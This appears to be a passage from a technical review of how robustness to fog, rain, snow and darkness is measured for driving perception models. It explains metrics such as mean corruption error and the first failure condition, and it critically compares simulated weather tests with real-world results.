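With *λ* = 5, the three models failed 4,448 times in fog and 741 times in rain, and one model accounted for 4,112 of the fog failures. These counts depend heavily on the tolerance, and raising *λ* from 1 to 10 cuts the rain failures from 6,133 to 63. By the paper's figures, *λ* = 5 still allows one model's steering to be off by about 14 degrees, in a car that steers at most 25 degrees either way. The rule also gives a less accurate model a wider tolerance. The team checked the reported failures by hand and judged only 57 of those in fog and rain to be false alarms.

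### When the fog hides the answer

The rule stops working in dense fog. At 50 metres' visibility, as in the earlier example, the picture no longer shows a pedestrian 100 metres away. A test that reuses the label from the clear image still counts a miss when the detector reports nobody. It also rewards a detector that guesses a person is there, perhaps because its training images often showed people at that crossing. Tests of steering models have the same problem, because once fog hides the road, a model can match the original angle only by luck or by having memorised the route.

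The right output can change even when everything is visible. A careful driver slows down in fog, so a test of the van's speed needs an *f<sub>O</sub>* that lowers the expected speed as visibility falls. Otherwise the test will count sensible driving as an error.

A pedestrian hidden by fog is still in the road, so the van's testers need two counts. The first includes every miss within the stopping distance, whatever the cause. These misses count against the van and are a reason to narrow its operational design domain (ODD). The second count is for the detector and includes only misses where the person was still visible in the image. It requires a limit on how far the weather may degrade the image.

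### Limits from human eyesight

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) set such limits by experiment in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. About 2,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose between "car" and "not car". The team had altered half the pictures, each with one of eight effects, including frost, blur, noise and brightness changes, selected with the help of the CV-HAZOP checklist. For each effect, the team used 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures, and five people judged each picture.

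The same software setting can affect pictures differently, as brightening reveals objects in a dark street but washes them out in a sunny one. The team therefore scored the visual change in each picture from 0 to 1, using standard formulas for how much visible information survives. It sorted the pictures by this score and looked for the point where people began to do significantly worse than on the originals. For frost, people's accuracy held steady up to a score of 0.84, and they gave the same answers as before up to 0.91.

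Up to the first limit, a model must be at least as accurate as it is on the original pictures. Up to the second, its answers must be as stable as they are when the change is barely visible. Testers can check this stability without labels.

None of the 13 classifiers the team tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, but failing did not always mean a large loss of accuracy. In frost, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell only from 99.57 to 99.07 per cent. The pass rule is strict because it adds a margin for uncertainty to the measured loss and requires the total to be zero or less. For ResNet-50 in noisy pictures, the loss was 0.45 percentage points and the margin was 1.00, so with that margin even a classifier that lost no accuracy would have failed.

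The limits don't transfer easily either. For a collection of much smaller pictures, the frost limit was 0.61 instead of 0.84. A limit based on statistical significance also depends on the number of participants, because with fewer of them, accuracy has to drop further before the drop is significant. Hu and colleagues did not test fog, rain or snow. The van's testers would have to run their own trial, with pictures from the van's camera, pedestrians at known distances and fog measured in metres of visibility.

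### Mean corruption error

After deciding which answers are wrong, testers have to summarise them. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a single score for ImageNet-C, although some of its corruptions are much harder than others. Their solution was to divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For model *f* and corruption *c*, with *E<sub>s,c</sub>* the error rate at severity *s*, the corruption error is

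$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

Suppose a model and AlexNet have these error rates in fog:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 30% | 35% | 45% | 50% | 60% | 220 |
| AlexNet | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% | 400 |

The model's corruption error for fog is 220/400, or 55 per cent. The mean corruption error is the average of this figure over all 15 corruptions.

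A relative version first subtracts each model's error on clean pictures, to measure how much error the corruption adds. If the clean errors are 24 per cent for the model and 44 per cent for AlexNet, the relative error is (220 − 5 × 24)/(400 − 5 × 44), or about 56 per cent.

These are some of the original results from 2019, in per cent:

| Classifier | Clean error | Mean corruption error | Snow | Frost | Fog |
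|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 101 | 103 | 97 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 89 | 86 | 75 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 78 | 75 | 66 |

The last row compares ResNet-50's errors with AlexNet's, so the 66 per cent for fog means that ResNet-50 made 66 per cent as many errors in fog as AlexNet did, not that it got 66 per cent of the foggy pictures wrong. Its lower figure for fog than for snow means that it improved more on AlexNet in fog, not necessarily that it made fewer errors there. On the relative measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible progress from AlexNet to ResNet, so most of the improvement came from better recognition in general. Later models have improved much more. DINOv2, the 2023 model that did badly in optimised snow, has a mean corruption error of about 28 per cent.

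An average over 15 corruptions can hide a serious weakness in one of them. SqueezeNet's mean is only slightly worse than AlexNet's, but its corruption error on heavily compressed JPEG pictures is 134 per cent, which would matter to a company that compresses its video. Suppose one model has a corruption error of 50 per cent on 14 corruptions and 120 per cent on fog, while another has 60 per cent on all 15. The first has the better mean, 54.7 per cent against 60, but if AlexNet gets 80 per cent of foggy pictures wrong, the first model gets 96 per cent wrong.

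Averaging over severities has a similar effect. A detector with error rates of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 80 per cent at the five levels has the same mean as one with 20 per cent at every level. The van could use the first detector with a visibility limit that excludes level 5, but no limit would help with the second. The testers should therefore report every condition and severity separately, with the worst result next to the mean.

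### Where detection first fails

Pettersen and Zhu avoided fixed severity levels by looking for the point where each detector's output first changes. They took 100 pictures, 60 of them from dashcams, and used a road-image library to add fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, extra brightness or darkness. The intensity rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 2.5. For detector *M*, picture *x* and simulated condition *φ*, the first failure is at

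$$\mathrm{FFC}_\varphi(x,M)=\min\{\,i : M(x)\not\approx M(\varphi(x,i))\,\},$$

where ≈ means that the detector reports the same class in nearly the same place. The final score is the average over all the pictures, so a higher score means that the detector withstood more. The scores are in per cent of maximum intensity:

| Condition | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
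| Fog | 70.0 | 61.1 | 59.0 | 54.2 |
| Rain | 62.1 | 40.2 | 39.4 | 40.4 |
| Snow | 36.5 | 15.1 | 19.3 | 12.5 |
| Shadow | 51.2 | 19.5 | 20.2 | 10.4 |
| Sun flare | 84.4 | 52.7 | 50.4 | 54.5 |
| Brightness | 100.0 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 16.5 |
| Darkness | 98.8 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| Average | 71.9 | 43.5 | 43.0 | 39.6 |

Faster R-CNN came first in every condition. The order of the other three depends on the condition, and Detectron2, last overall, beat both YOLO models in sun flare. Its average of 39.6 also gives little hint that it typically failed at about 10 per cent shadow. (Detectron2 is a software library that includes versions of Faster R-CNN, so the difference between the two may come from training and settings as much as from design.)

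The measure has some problems as a safety test. It compares each output with the detector's own output on the clear picture, so a detector that makes the same mistake on both gets a perfect score. It also uses only the best-recognised object in each picture, so a detector could miss every pedestrian in the altered picture and still pass because it reports the same large car.

Faster R-CNN first failed at an average fog level of 70 per cent, and the paper treats this as the limit above which relying on the detector is dangerous. That limit is too high because many pictures failed at lower levels. The standard deviation was 18.4 points, so if the first failures follow a bell curve, about one picture in 20 failed below 40 per cent, which would be a better starting point for a limit. Pettersen and Zhu say that users must convert the paper's thresholds into metres of visibility before applying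 them, and a 40 per cent limit would need the same conversion.

The simulation may also explain some of the low scores. In snow, the confidence of all four detectors fell sharply between 0 and 2.5 per cent intensity and then gradually recovered. Pettersen and Zhu attribute this to the snow software, whose effect did not increase smoothly. The recovery is also a reason to test every step instead of using a faster search that keeps halving the range, because that search is reliable only if a detector that fails at one intensity also fails at every higher one.

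### Retraining on simulated weather

The obvious way to fix a weakness is to train the detector on pictures like those it failed on. Pettersen and Zhu compared four versions of a detector that finds traffic cones for a driverless racing car. The original averaged 83.9 per cent over the seven conditions. A version trained further on all seven averaged 89.6 per cent, and versions with still more training scored slightly lower.

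The gain from retraining varied with the conditions. The score for sun flare rose from 65 to 92.5 per cent, while the scores for rain and darkness rose by only 2 to 5 points. In snow, even the best retrained version scored lower than the original, at 69.7 per cent against 72.4. The extra training data also included more orange cones, which the original set had lacked, so the weather pictures may not account for all of the gain. The team also tested with the same software that had produced the training pictures, which favours the retrained versions.

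Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, got more encouraging results using different software for training and testing. They trained two models on general image changes, such as noise, blur, and simple fog and snow effects, then tested them in weather rendered by driving simulators. One model, SegFormer, assigns every pixel to a class such as road or vehicle. The overlap between its output and the correct classes rose from 0.385 to 0.650 in rain and from 0.365 to 0.520 in fog. The other, a lane-keeping model called DAVE-2, completed more of its test roads.

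| Weather | DAVE-2's success before | DAVE-2's success after |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 64% | 78% |
| Fog | 14% | 57% |
| Rain | 42% | 78% |
| Snow | 35% | 78% |

The success rate in clear weather also rose by 14 points, which suggests that some of the improvement came from training on new roads and not from the image changes. A third version, retrained on the same roads with unaltered images, would have separated the two effects. The retrained model steered less smoothly in most conditions. In clear weather, the team's measure of sideways jitter rose from 2.32 to 5.20 per cent.

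In Tian and colleagues' experiment, retraining one steering model on simulated fog and rain cut its mean squared error in fog from 0.18 to 0.10 and slightly improved its results on clear images. Retraining often helps with the effects it covers, and sometimes with related ones. The snow result for the racing cones and the findings of the taxiing study are both good reasons to rerun the tests for every condition after retraining.

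### A stop sign at 25 metres

A detector's score is more useful if it depends on how far away the object is when the vehicle has to react. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* applies this idea to a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h) in CARLA. The team, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calculated the stopping distance in metres as

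$$sd=\frac{s\,r}{3.6}+\frac{s^2}{250f},$$

where *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* is the reaction time in seconds and *f* is the friction between tyre and road. It set the distance at 25.55 metres for a dry road. Five detectors examined each image: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR. To pass, their average confidence in the sign had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres away and stay there.

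The first set of 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. Another 1,056 scenarios used more severe weather and more kinds of obstruction. Fog and low sun hurt performance most. In YOLOv8's results, which the paper presents as typical, confidence fell steadily as fog density rose to 67 per cent of the simulator's maximum, whether or not something partly hid the sign. The lowest sun setting in the first set was 10 degrees below the horizon, which the paper describes as night, so "low sun" there means darkness. Only one of the published examples concerns glare.

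The pass mark is also too lenient in the rain. The team calculated that a car with a one-second reaction time needs about 51 metres to stop on a wet road, but the test used the dry-road distance throughout. A set of detectors that recognised the sign at 30 metres in heavy rain would have passed the test, even though the car would have run past the sign.

Averaging the confidence of five detectors also makes the result harder to interpret, since a real car would not normally use that average. If four detectors have a confidence of 0.90 and the fifth misses the sign, the average is 0.72, which counts as a failure. The team also reports how much the detectors disagreed, as a sign of uncertainty. Low disagreement does not always mean the detectors are right, because they also agree when all five miss the sign.

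The published examples also show why testers need a clear-weather run to compare with. In four of them, a parked ambulance hid part of the sign:

| Weather | Distance at which average confidence reached 0.75 for good |
|---|---|
| Clear day | About 13.5 m |
| Heavy rain by day | 11–12 m |
| Heavy rain at night | About 12.5 m |
| Cloud, rain and fog at night | 11–12 m |

All four failed badly. The first row shows that the ambulance was enough to cause the failure, and the weather made the result only another metre or two worse. Without the first row, the last row would look like a failure caused by bad weather.

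### When component scores and driving results disagree

Even a good measure of detection doesn't show what the vehicle will do, partly because detection depends on the cut-off score. Suppose light haze lowers the detector's confidence in a pedestrian from 0.9 to 0.3. The van's engineers could lower the cut-off to 0.3 to detect the pedestrian again, but that might raise false detections from one in 100,000 images to one in 100. At 30 images per second, that is a change from about one false detection an hour to one every three seconds. The detector would find the pedestrian in haze as it did in clear weather, but a van that brakes every three seconds would be unusable.

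Lambertenghi and colleagues measured both component scores and driving scores. They found 38 types of image change in the literature and tested most of them at five intensities. They used SegFormer for the component score. DAVE-2 drove ten roads at each intensity in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, for the driving score.

| Image change | SegFormer's overlap | Success in Udacity | Success in Donkey Car |
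|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Poisson noise | 0.50 | 100% | 98% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

In the Udacity simulator, DAVE-2 failed in 35 of its 50 runs in snow but drove perfectly through Poisson noise, a grainy effect typical of dim light. SegFormer's score would have led a tester to worry about the noise and ignore the snow.

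SegFormer only labelled pixels and DAVE-2 only drove, so some of the disagreement must come from differences between the two models. The results are still a good reason not to use one model's component score to predict another's driving. The driving results also depended on the simulator, with more failures in Udacity than in Donkey Car. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest the likely reason is that Udacity moves the car through friction at its wheels, while Donkey Car simply updates its position.

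The type of failure matters as well. In all 35 snow failures in Udacity, the car left the road. With increased colour saturation in Donkey Car, all 27 failures were timeouts, in which the car stayed on the road but took more than 200 seconds. Both types count equally in a success rate, although driving too slowly is much less dangerous than leaving the road.

*Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, replaces success and failure with a graded score called "Total Risk", which combines how soon an incident would happen, how close the vehicle comes and how severe the impact would be. The thesis applies it under 24 conditions to two models, UniAD and ST-P3, which turn camera images into driving decisions. When cameras failed, UniAD detected nothing, while ST-P3 reported objects that weren't there. Both would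 do badly on a component test, but UniAD might drive into a pedestrian and ST-P3 might brake unnecessarily, so they need different safeguards.

For the van, the clearest test is to run the detector and the driving software together and record the results of both in every run. The testers can then check which detection errors lead to late braking.

### Telling a weak spot from chance

Some differences in a results table are due to chance. In Pettersen and Zhu's snow test, the older YOLOv5s scored 4.2 points higher than YOLOv11s, and they conclude that the newer model's extra training had reduced its robustness. But the gap could easily be due to chance, because scores varied so much from picture to picture that, with 100 pictures, the difference has a standard error of about 2.9 points if we treat the two sets of scores as independent.

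Matching clear and foggy pictures removes variation that has nothing to do with the weather. Suppose the van's testers have 1,000 clear pictures and a foggy copy of each, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 40 clear pictures and 70 foggy ones. It misses 25 pedestrians in both versions, perhaps because they are small or half hidden, and fog is not the reason for those misses. That leaves 15 missed only in the clear version and 45 missed only in the fog. The difference is 30 misses, with a standard error of about √(15 + 45), or 7.7. With two unrelated sets of 1,000 pictures, the standard error would be about 10.2.

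Rerunning a test with new random seeds, as with the 200 snowfalls, also helps. Hu and colleagues drew 200 batches of 50 pictures at random, allowing repeats, to estimate the uncertainty in each score. They considered the number of batches sufficient if a second run with a different seed gave similar results. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so a thousand frames from ten clips are closer to ten independent tests than to a thousand. The van's testers should therefore resample whole clips. To find out whether a training method helps, they should also train several copies of the detector from different random starts.

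A large search will turn up some apparent weaknesses by chance. If the testers check 1,024 combinations of weather and flag any result that would occur by luck one time in 20, they can expect about 51 false alarms from a detector with no weak spots. They can filter out these false alarms by testing the flagged combinations again on new pictures.

The testers also need to break the results down by distance. Suppose two detectors look at the same 1,000 pedestrians in fog:

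| Distance | Pedestrians | Detector A's misses | Detector B's misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 m | 200 | 2 | 20 |
| 20 to 40 m | 300 | 18 | 30 |
| Over 40 m | 500 | 180 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |

Detector A is the better choice for this van. Detector B misses half as many people overall, but ten times as many within 20 metres, where the van has to start braking.

Pettersen and Zhu name object size and distance among the likely reasons for the large variation between their pictures, but measured neither. Testers should record both, because fog removes more contrast from distant objects, whatever their size. A child 1.1 metres tall at 18 metres looks as tall in the picture as a 1.75-metre adult at about 29 metres. In fog with 50 metres' visibility, the child keeps 34 per cent of their contrast and the adult only 18 per cent. If the detector misses both, it probably has trouble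 with small figures, and testers should check whether it also misses the child in clear air. If it finds the child but misses the adult, the fog is more likely the cause.

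## Whether simulated failures predict real ones

Suppose the van's testers find that their detector starts to miss pedestrians 18 metres away when simulated visibility drops to 70 metres. Before the company relies on that figure, they need to know whether the detector will miss the same people in real fog. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) defines the reality gap as the difference between something simulated, such as a camera image or a vehicle's behaviour, and its real counterpart. A simulation that is gentler than real weather can hide failures and give testers false confidence, while one that is too harsh can produce false alarms and leave engineers working on faults in the simulator.

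### Three claims and a table of 1,000 situations

People who call a simulation "validated" may mean that its images look real, that the model's score drops about as much as it does in real weather, or that the model fails in the same situations. These claims are largely independent. To decide which failures to fix, testers need evidence that the situations that cause failure in simulation also cause it in real weather.

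In an invented example, testers define 1,000 situations, each with a particular street, pedestrian position and fog condition. They run the detector in each, once in the simulator and once outdoors.

| | Fails outdoors | Works outdoors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator reports a failure | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Simulator reports no failure | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The simulator finds 30 of the 50 real failures, or 60 per cent. It misses the other 20, which creates false confidence, and raises 70 false alarms. Simulated and real results match in 910 of the 1,000 situations, fewer than the 950 that would match if the simulator never reported a failure.

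This simulator is still useful for deciding where to test outdoors. A situation it flags has a 30 per cent chance of being a real failure, compared with 5 per cent for one picked at random. The simulator is much less useful as proof of safety, because 2.2 per cent of the situations it passes are real failures.

The simulated failure rate is also twice the real one. The testers could make the rates match by thinning the simulated fog until the simulator flags exactly 50 situations, but those might still be the wrong 50. If they were picked at random, only two or three would be real failures.

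False alarms are easier to discover than missed failures. Testers who test only the 100 flagged situations outdoors will find all 70 false alarms but none of the 20 missed failures. To find those, they also need to test some of the 900 situations that passed. If they pick 100 of these at random, they can expect to find about two missed failures, with a 9 per cent chance of finding none.

Outdoor tests don't produce exactly the same failures each time. If two drives in equally thick fog each produced 50 failures but shared only 35, a simulator that reproduced 30 of the first drive's failures would predict them nearly as well as the second drive did. Testers should therefore repeat some outdoor runs to learn how much of the disagreement comes from the simulator.

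### Pictures that look real

In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) examined only how realistic simulated conditions look. They added fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 clear-day photographs using two rule-based image libraries and four generative models. They then used three vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, to judge whether each result was convincing and kept the scene intact. Pictures from the best generative model passed about 3.6 times as often as those from the better library. Fog was the easiest condition to imitate, and night remained difficult.

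For most conditions, the leading generative models did at least as well as real bad-weather photographs, some of which the judges rejected. A picture can evidently match a judge's idea of rain better than real rain does. (The comparison is rough, because the judges saw the real photographs alone and the edited ones beside their originals. Two of the three judges also came from companies whose generators were in the test.)

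Ruck and colleagues did not run a detector on the pictures. If a generator leaves a pedestrian with 60 per cent of their contrast in fog that should leave 34 per cent, the picture may look convincing, but the detector will find the person more easily than it would in real fog.

Measuring how realistic simulated weather looks, instead of judging it by eye, still doesn't show whether simulated failures predict real ones. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, compares its simulated rain and snow with real photographs on two measurements each, and requires every severity level to fall within the middle 80 per cent of the real values. The paper states that this does not check whether rankings of models carry over to real weather.

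The amount a corruption changes a picture is also a poor guide to how much it harms a model. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) found no simple relationship between how much 15 simulated corruptions changed the pixels and how much they harmed a detector. Noise that altered only a few pixels did severe damage. A simulator that reproduces fog accurately but omits the camera's noise could therefore produce convincing images and still give the wrong result.

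### Asking a classifier whether lidar snow is real

Few people can judge whether a lidar scan looks like snow, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, trained two classifiers to do it. One learned to distinguish scans recorded in real snow from those recorded in clear weather, and the other did the same for fog. The team then tested both on scans from KITTI, the street recordings used in several earlier examples, after adding simulated weather to about half the scans.

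| Classifier | Accuracy on held-back real scans | Accuracy on clear and simulated scans |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 99.11% | 97.13% |
| Fog | 80.00% | 92.60% |

This is good evidence that the simulated snow shares features with real snow that clear scans lack. It does not show that the amount of snow is right, because each classifier chose between only two labels. A simulation with far too much snow might score even higher. The fog classifier did better on the simulated data than on the real data. Li and colleagues attribute its lower accuracy on real scans to a small training set, but exaggerated simulated fog would produce the same pattern.

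The team also measured distances between groups of scans, using features from inside the classifiers. Simulated snow was much closer to real snow (0.055) than to clear scans (0.145). This adds less evidence than it seems to, because the snow classifier had learned those features to separate snow from clear air. Any scan it classified as snowy would tend to be close to real snow on this measure.

The team could not use this check for rain because real raindrops changed the scans too little for a classifier to detect. They compared real and simulated rain by eye and found them highly similar. Yet the simulated rain lowered eight detectors' average precision on cars by 26 points on average. Average precision is a score from 0 to 100 that accounts for both missed and false detections. The drop was about the same at the lightest and heaviest settings.

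The 26-point drop for cars probably stems from a peculiarity of the KITTI recordings. About 59 per cent of the lidar points on cars have a recorded reflection strength of zero, and the simulated rain easily removes such points. For pedestrians the share is 10 per cent, and the detectors lost only 2.4 points. Much of the drop for cars would therefore probably not occur in real rain, even though the simulated scans looked right.

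### Two studies that seem to disagree

A study by Michaelis and colleagues is often cited as evidence that simulated corruptions predict real performance. They trained one Faster R-CNN detector on ordinary pictures alone and another on ordinary pictures plus copies repainted in the textures of random paintings, which were meant to make the detector rely less on texture. The table gives each detector's average precision.

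| Test | Weather | Ordinary pictures | With repainted copies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes with 15 corruptions | Simulated | 12.2 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| Fog, visibility about 150 m | Simulated | 18.7 | 26.2 | 7.5 |
| Rain | Real | 27.6 | 28.0 | 0.4 |
| Snow | Real | 23.6 | 24.2 | 0.6 |
| Night | Real | 21.5 | 22.5 | 1.0 |

Michaelis and colleagues conclude that performance on simulated and natural corruptions is connected, and they count fog as natural. But their foggy pictures came from the simulation by Sakaridis and colleagues described earlier, so they are not evidence about real fog. The results for real rain, snow and night all support this connection, though the gains are small. Rain left little room for improvement, because it lowered the ordinary detector's score by only 0.2 points, from 27.8 in clear weather. The real pictures came from BDD100k, a large collection of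 driving videos, and many of those labelled "rainy" just show a wet road.

The team also trained a version on repainted pictures only. It scored higher than the ordinary detector on the corrupted street scenes (14.7 to 12.2) but lower in real snow (18.7 to 23.6), so anyone choosing between the two training methods by their corruption scores would have picked the worse one for snow. The repainted-only version was already much weaker in clear weather, where it scored 20.9, although it lost a smaller share of its score when it snowed.

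Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, designed their study to separate general accuracy from resistance to change. They tested 204 image classifiers and found that accuracy on the standard test predicts accuracy on harder sets of real photographs very well. So they fitted a curve *β* to the ordinary models and measured how far each model *f* lies above it:

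$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy on the harder one. If ordinary models that score 80 per cent on the standard test usually score 70 per cent on the harder one, a model that scores 80 and 73 per cent has an effective robustness *ρ* of 3 percentage points.

Taori and colleagues compared models' robustness to a large set of simulated corruptions with their robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of photographs of the same kinds of objects as in ImageNet. Among models with special training or extra data, the two had a correlation of only 0.24. Models that stood out on simulated corruptions often had no advantage on the new photographs. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several real test sets, but the gains were small. At best, it reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from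 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues tested seven natural changes, including new photographs, unusual settings for objects and neighbouring video frames, but none was weather. There is little reason to expect an average over simulated fog, blur, noise and compression to predict results on those changes. Taori and colleagues accept that a particular simulated change may still predict a particular real one. Michaelis and colleagues compared versions of one detector design on tasks that were much more alike. Their two main versions scored almost the same in clear weather (27.8 and 27.7), so general accuracy doesn't explain the gains in rain and snow. For the van, a good average over 15 corruptions is weak evidence about performance in fog, and a test in simulated fog is a better place to start.

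### The same weather, simulated and real

Later studies have compared particular kinds of weather more directly. ACDC is a collection of street photographs taken at night or in real fog, rain or snow, each paired with a view of the same place in normal conditions. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, used it to test about two dozen models that assign a class to every pixel. They also tested the models on ordinary street photographs with the ImageNet-C corruptions at level 3, and calculated how closely the two sets of scores were related.

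| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that simulated corruptions are a reliable proxy and that researchers don't need to photograph real bad weather. The van's testers still have a good reason to do so, because simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. This is plausible, since the fog recipe doesn't account for distance. The weak result for night is also unsurprising, since the brightness recipe makes pictures lighter.

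The simulated snow looks quite unlike real snow to a person, but the models ranked in much the same order on both. A correlation across models doesn't measure the size of the drop in performance, though. It would be just as high if every model lost twice as much in real snow as in simulated snow. It also doesn't show that a model misses the same cars in both kinds of snow, and part of it may exist only because better models do better on everything.

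Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R-Bench*, compared the scores themselves. They drove about 700 km in Beijing with a camera, a lidar and two radars, trained detectors on the clear recordings, and tested them in real and simulated bad weather. These are the average precisions for cars:

| Sensor and condition | Real | Simulated, by method |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, light snow | 25.2 | 21.8 to 31.4 |
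| Camera, moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4 to 22.4 |
| Camera, fog | 7.9 | 22.7 to 30.6 |
| Lidar, light snow | 54.1 | 15.1 to 33.2 |
| Lidar, moderate snow | 58.2 | 18.6 to 33.2 |
| Lidar, fog | 37.6 | 24.4 |

(The camera rows omit one method that scored 38.8 in every condition, presumably because it left the pictures unchanged.)

The simulated fog seems too gentle on the camera, which scored 22.7 or higher in it but lower in real fog. The lidar scored 37.6 in the same real fog, so the cars there were probably not unusually hard to detect, and the simulation would give the van's testers false confidence. The lidar scored much lower in simulated snow than in real snow, but that comparison is doubtful because the simulated weather was added to recordings of other streets with other cars. Those cars may have been harder to detect, since no simulated lidar score exceeded 34.4 in any condition. Differences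 between scenes could also explain why the lidar did better in moderate snow than in light snow.

Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026), in *Failure or Drift?*, asked whether a simulation would lead an engineer to choose the right system. They tested programs that work out a vehicle's route from a single camera, including two learned ones, DPVO and DROID-SLAM. Their results on one KITTI drive suggest that the choice of simulator alone could determine which of these two a company buys. 2D image changes favoured DPVO in 30 of 43 comparisons, while changes that used depth or other physical structure favoured DROID-SLAM in all 33.

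The team then combined some of these effects with a change in contrast and compared the results with real drives from 4Seasons, a dataset recorded in different seasons, weather and light.

| Simulated condition | Real drive | Better program in simulation | Better program on the real drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Rainy afternoon | DROID-SLAM, by 18.0 m | DROID-SLAM, by 16.4 m |
| Fog | Winter morning | DROID-SLAM, by 2.3 m | DROID-SLAM, by 5.2 m |
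| Changed brightness | Cloudy evening | DROID-SLAM, by 5.5 m | DPVO, by 10.9 m |

Thomas and colleagues describe this as transfer in two conditions out of three. That is thin evidence, since coin tosses would get at least two of the three right half the time. Each real condition was tested in a single drive, on a different route from the simulated one, and which program did better varied by route even in clear weather. A winter morning also only loosely matches fog. The evening result is still a useful counterexample. Thomas and colleagues point out that a uniform change in brightness leaves out headlights, uneven lighting, automatic exposure and camera noise.

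Another approach is to train on simulated weather and test in real weather. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) reports such a test on K-Radar, which includes real rain, sleet, fog and snow. A new training method beat an earlier one by 2.7 or 3.6 points, depending on the set-up. So a method's advantage from training on simulated weather can carry over to real weather, but the comparison does not measure whether failures in simulation predicted the real ones.

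### What 235 studies measured

Direct evidence is also scarce outside weather testing. Lambertenghi and colleagues searched 4,195 publications and found 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the reality gap in tests of automated driving. Of these, 76 per cent try to reduce the gap, mostly by making traffic scenarios or sensor data more realistic.

Of the studies, 94 per cent report some kind of measurement or validation. Lambertenghi and colleagues sort the measures into families that cover sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies, about 26 per cent, use measures from more than one family. A typical study can therefore show that its images are closer to real ones, or that its simulated car brakes more like a real one, but not both.

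A study can use just one family if it claims nothing more. For example, a team that improves the simulation of lidar echoes in fog doesn't have to measure braking unless it claims to predict crashes. Studies that use several families don't necessarily show that one difference causes another. Suppose simulated fog has too much contrast and the simulated van also brakes 0.2 seconds earlier than the real one. To find out whether the contrast is responsible, the testers have to correct it and change nothing else, as the taxiing study did when it switched off only the shadows.

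Lambertenghi and colleagues also distinguish between the real data used to build a simulator and the real data used to check it. A company might build a virtual street from thousands of real photographs and then compare its detector's results only with those from another simulator. The street would look real, but the company would not have tested whether the detector fails in the same way on real roads.

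### From one model, sensor or condition to another

The van's testers might show in outdoor tests that their simulator predicts most of their detector's misses in fog, but the company might replace the detector a year later. Li and colleagues' study of edited KITTI photographs measured how risky it would be to reuse the old results. They mapped the combinations of simulated weather in which each of three detectors reached an F1 score of 0.65. In 2,626 of 4,201 conditions (63 per cent), some detectors reached that score and others did not.

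When the team used a detector's own test results to predict whether it would pass in untested conditions, 0.95 per cent of the predictions were wrong. When they used another detector's results, 34.5 per cent were wrong. Correcting for one detector being generally better than another reduced this to 12.3 per cent, or 5.2 per cent with three times as many measurements. The remaining errors arise because detectors differ in how they respond to fog compared with darkness, which a single correction can't capture. The detectors were all tested on identical simulated pictures, so these error rates don't include the effect of the reality gap between simulation and a real street.

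If testers have measured the contrast of real objects at several distances and shown that the simulated fog reproduces it, that result still holds for a new detector because it concerns only the images. But they can't assume that a simulator that predicted the old detector's misses will predict the new one's, because the new detector may react to something they never checked, such as the texture of the noise.

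A simulation checked against one sensor needs further checks before it is used for another. Contrast measurements from a camera can't be used to check simulated false lidar echoes, and even a different camera has its own noise, exposure and lens. A check on one condition may not hold for another either. In Agnihotri and colleagues' study, a tester who had checked only the simulated snow would have trusted the simulated fog far too much.

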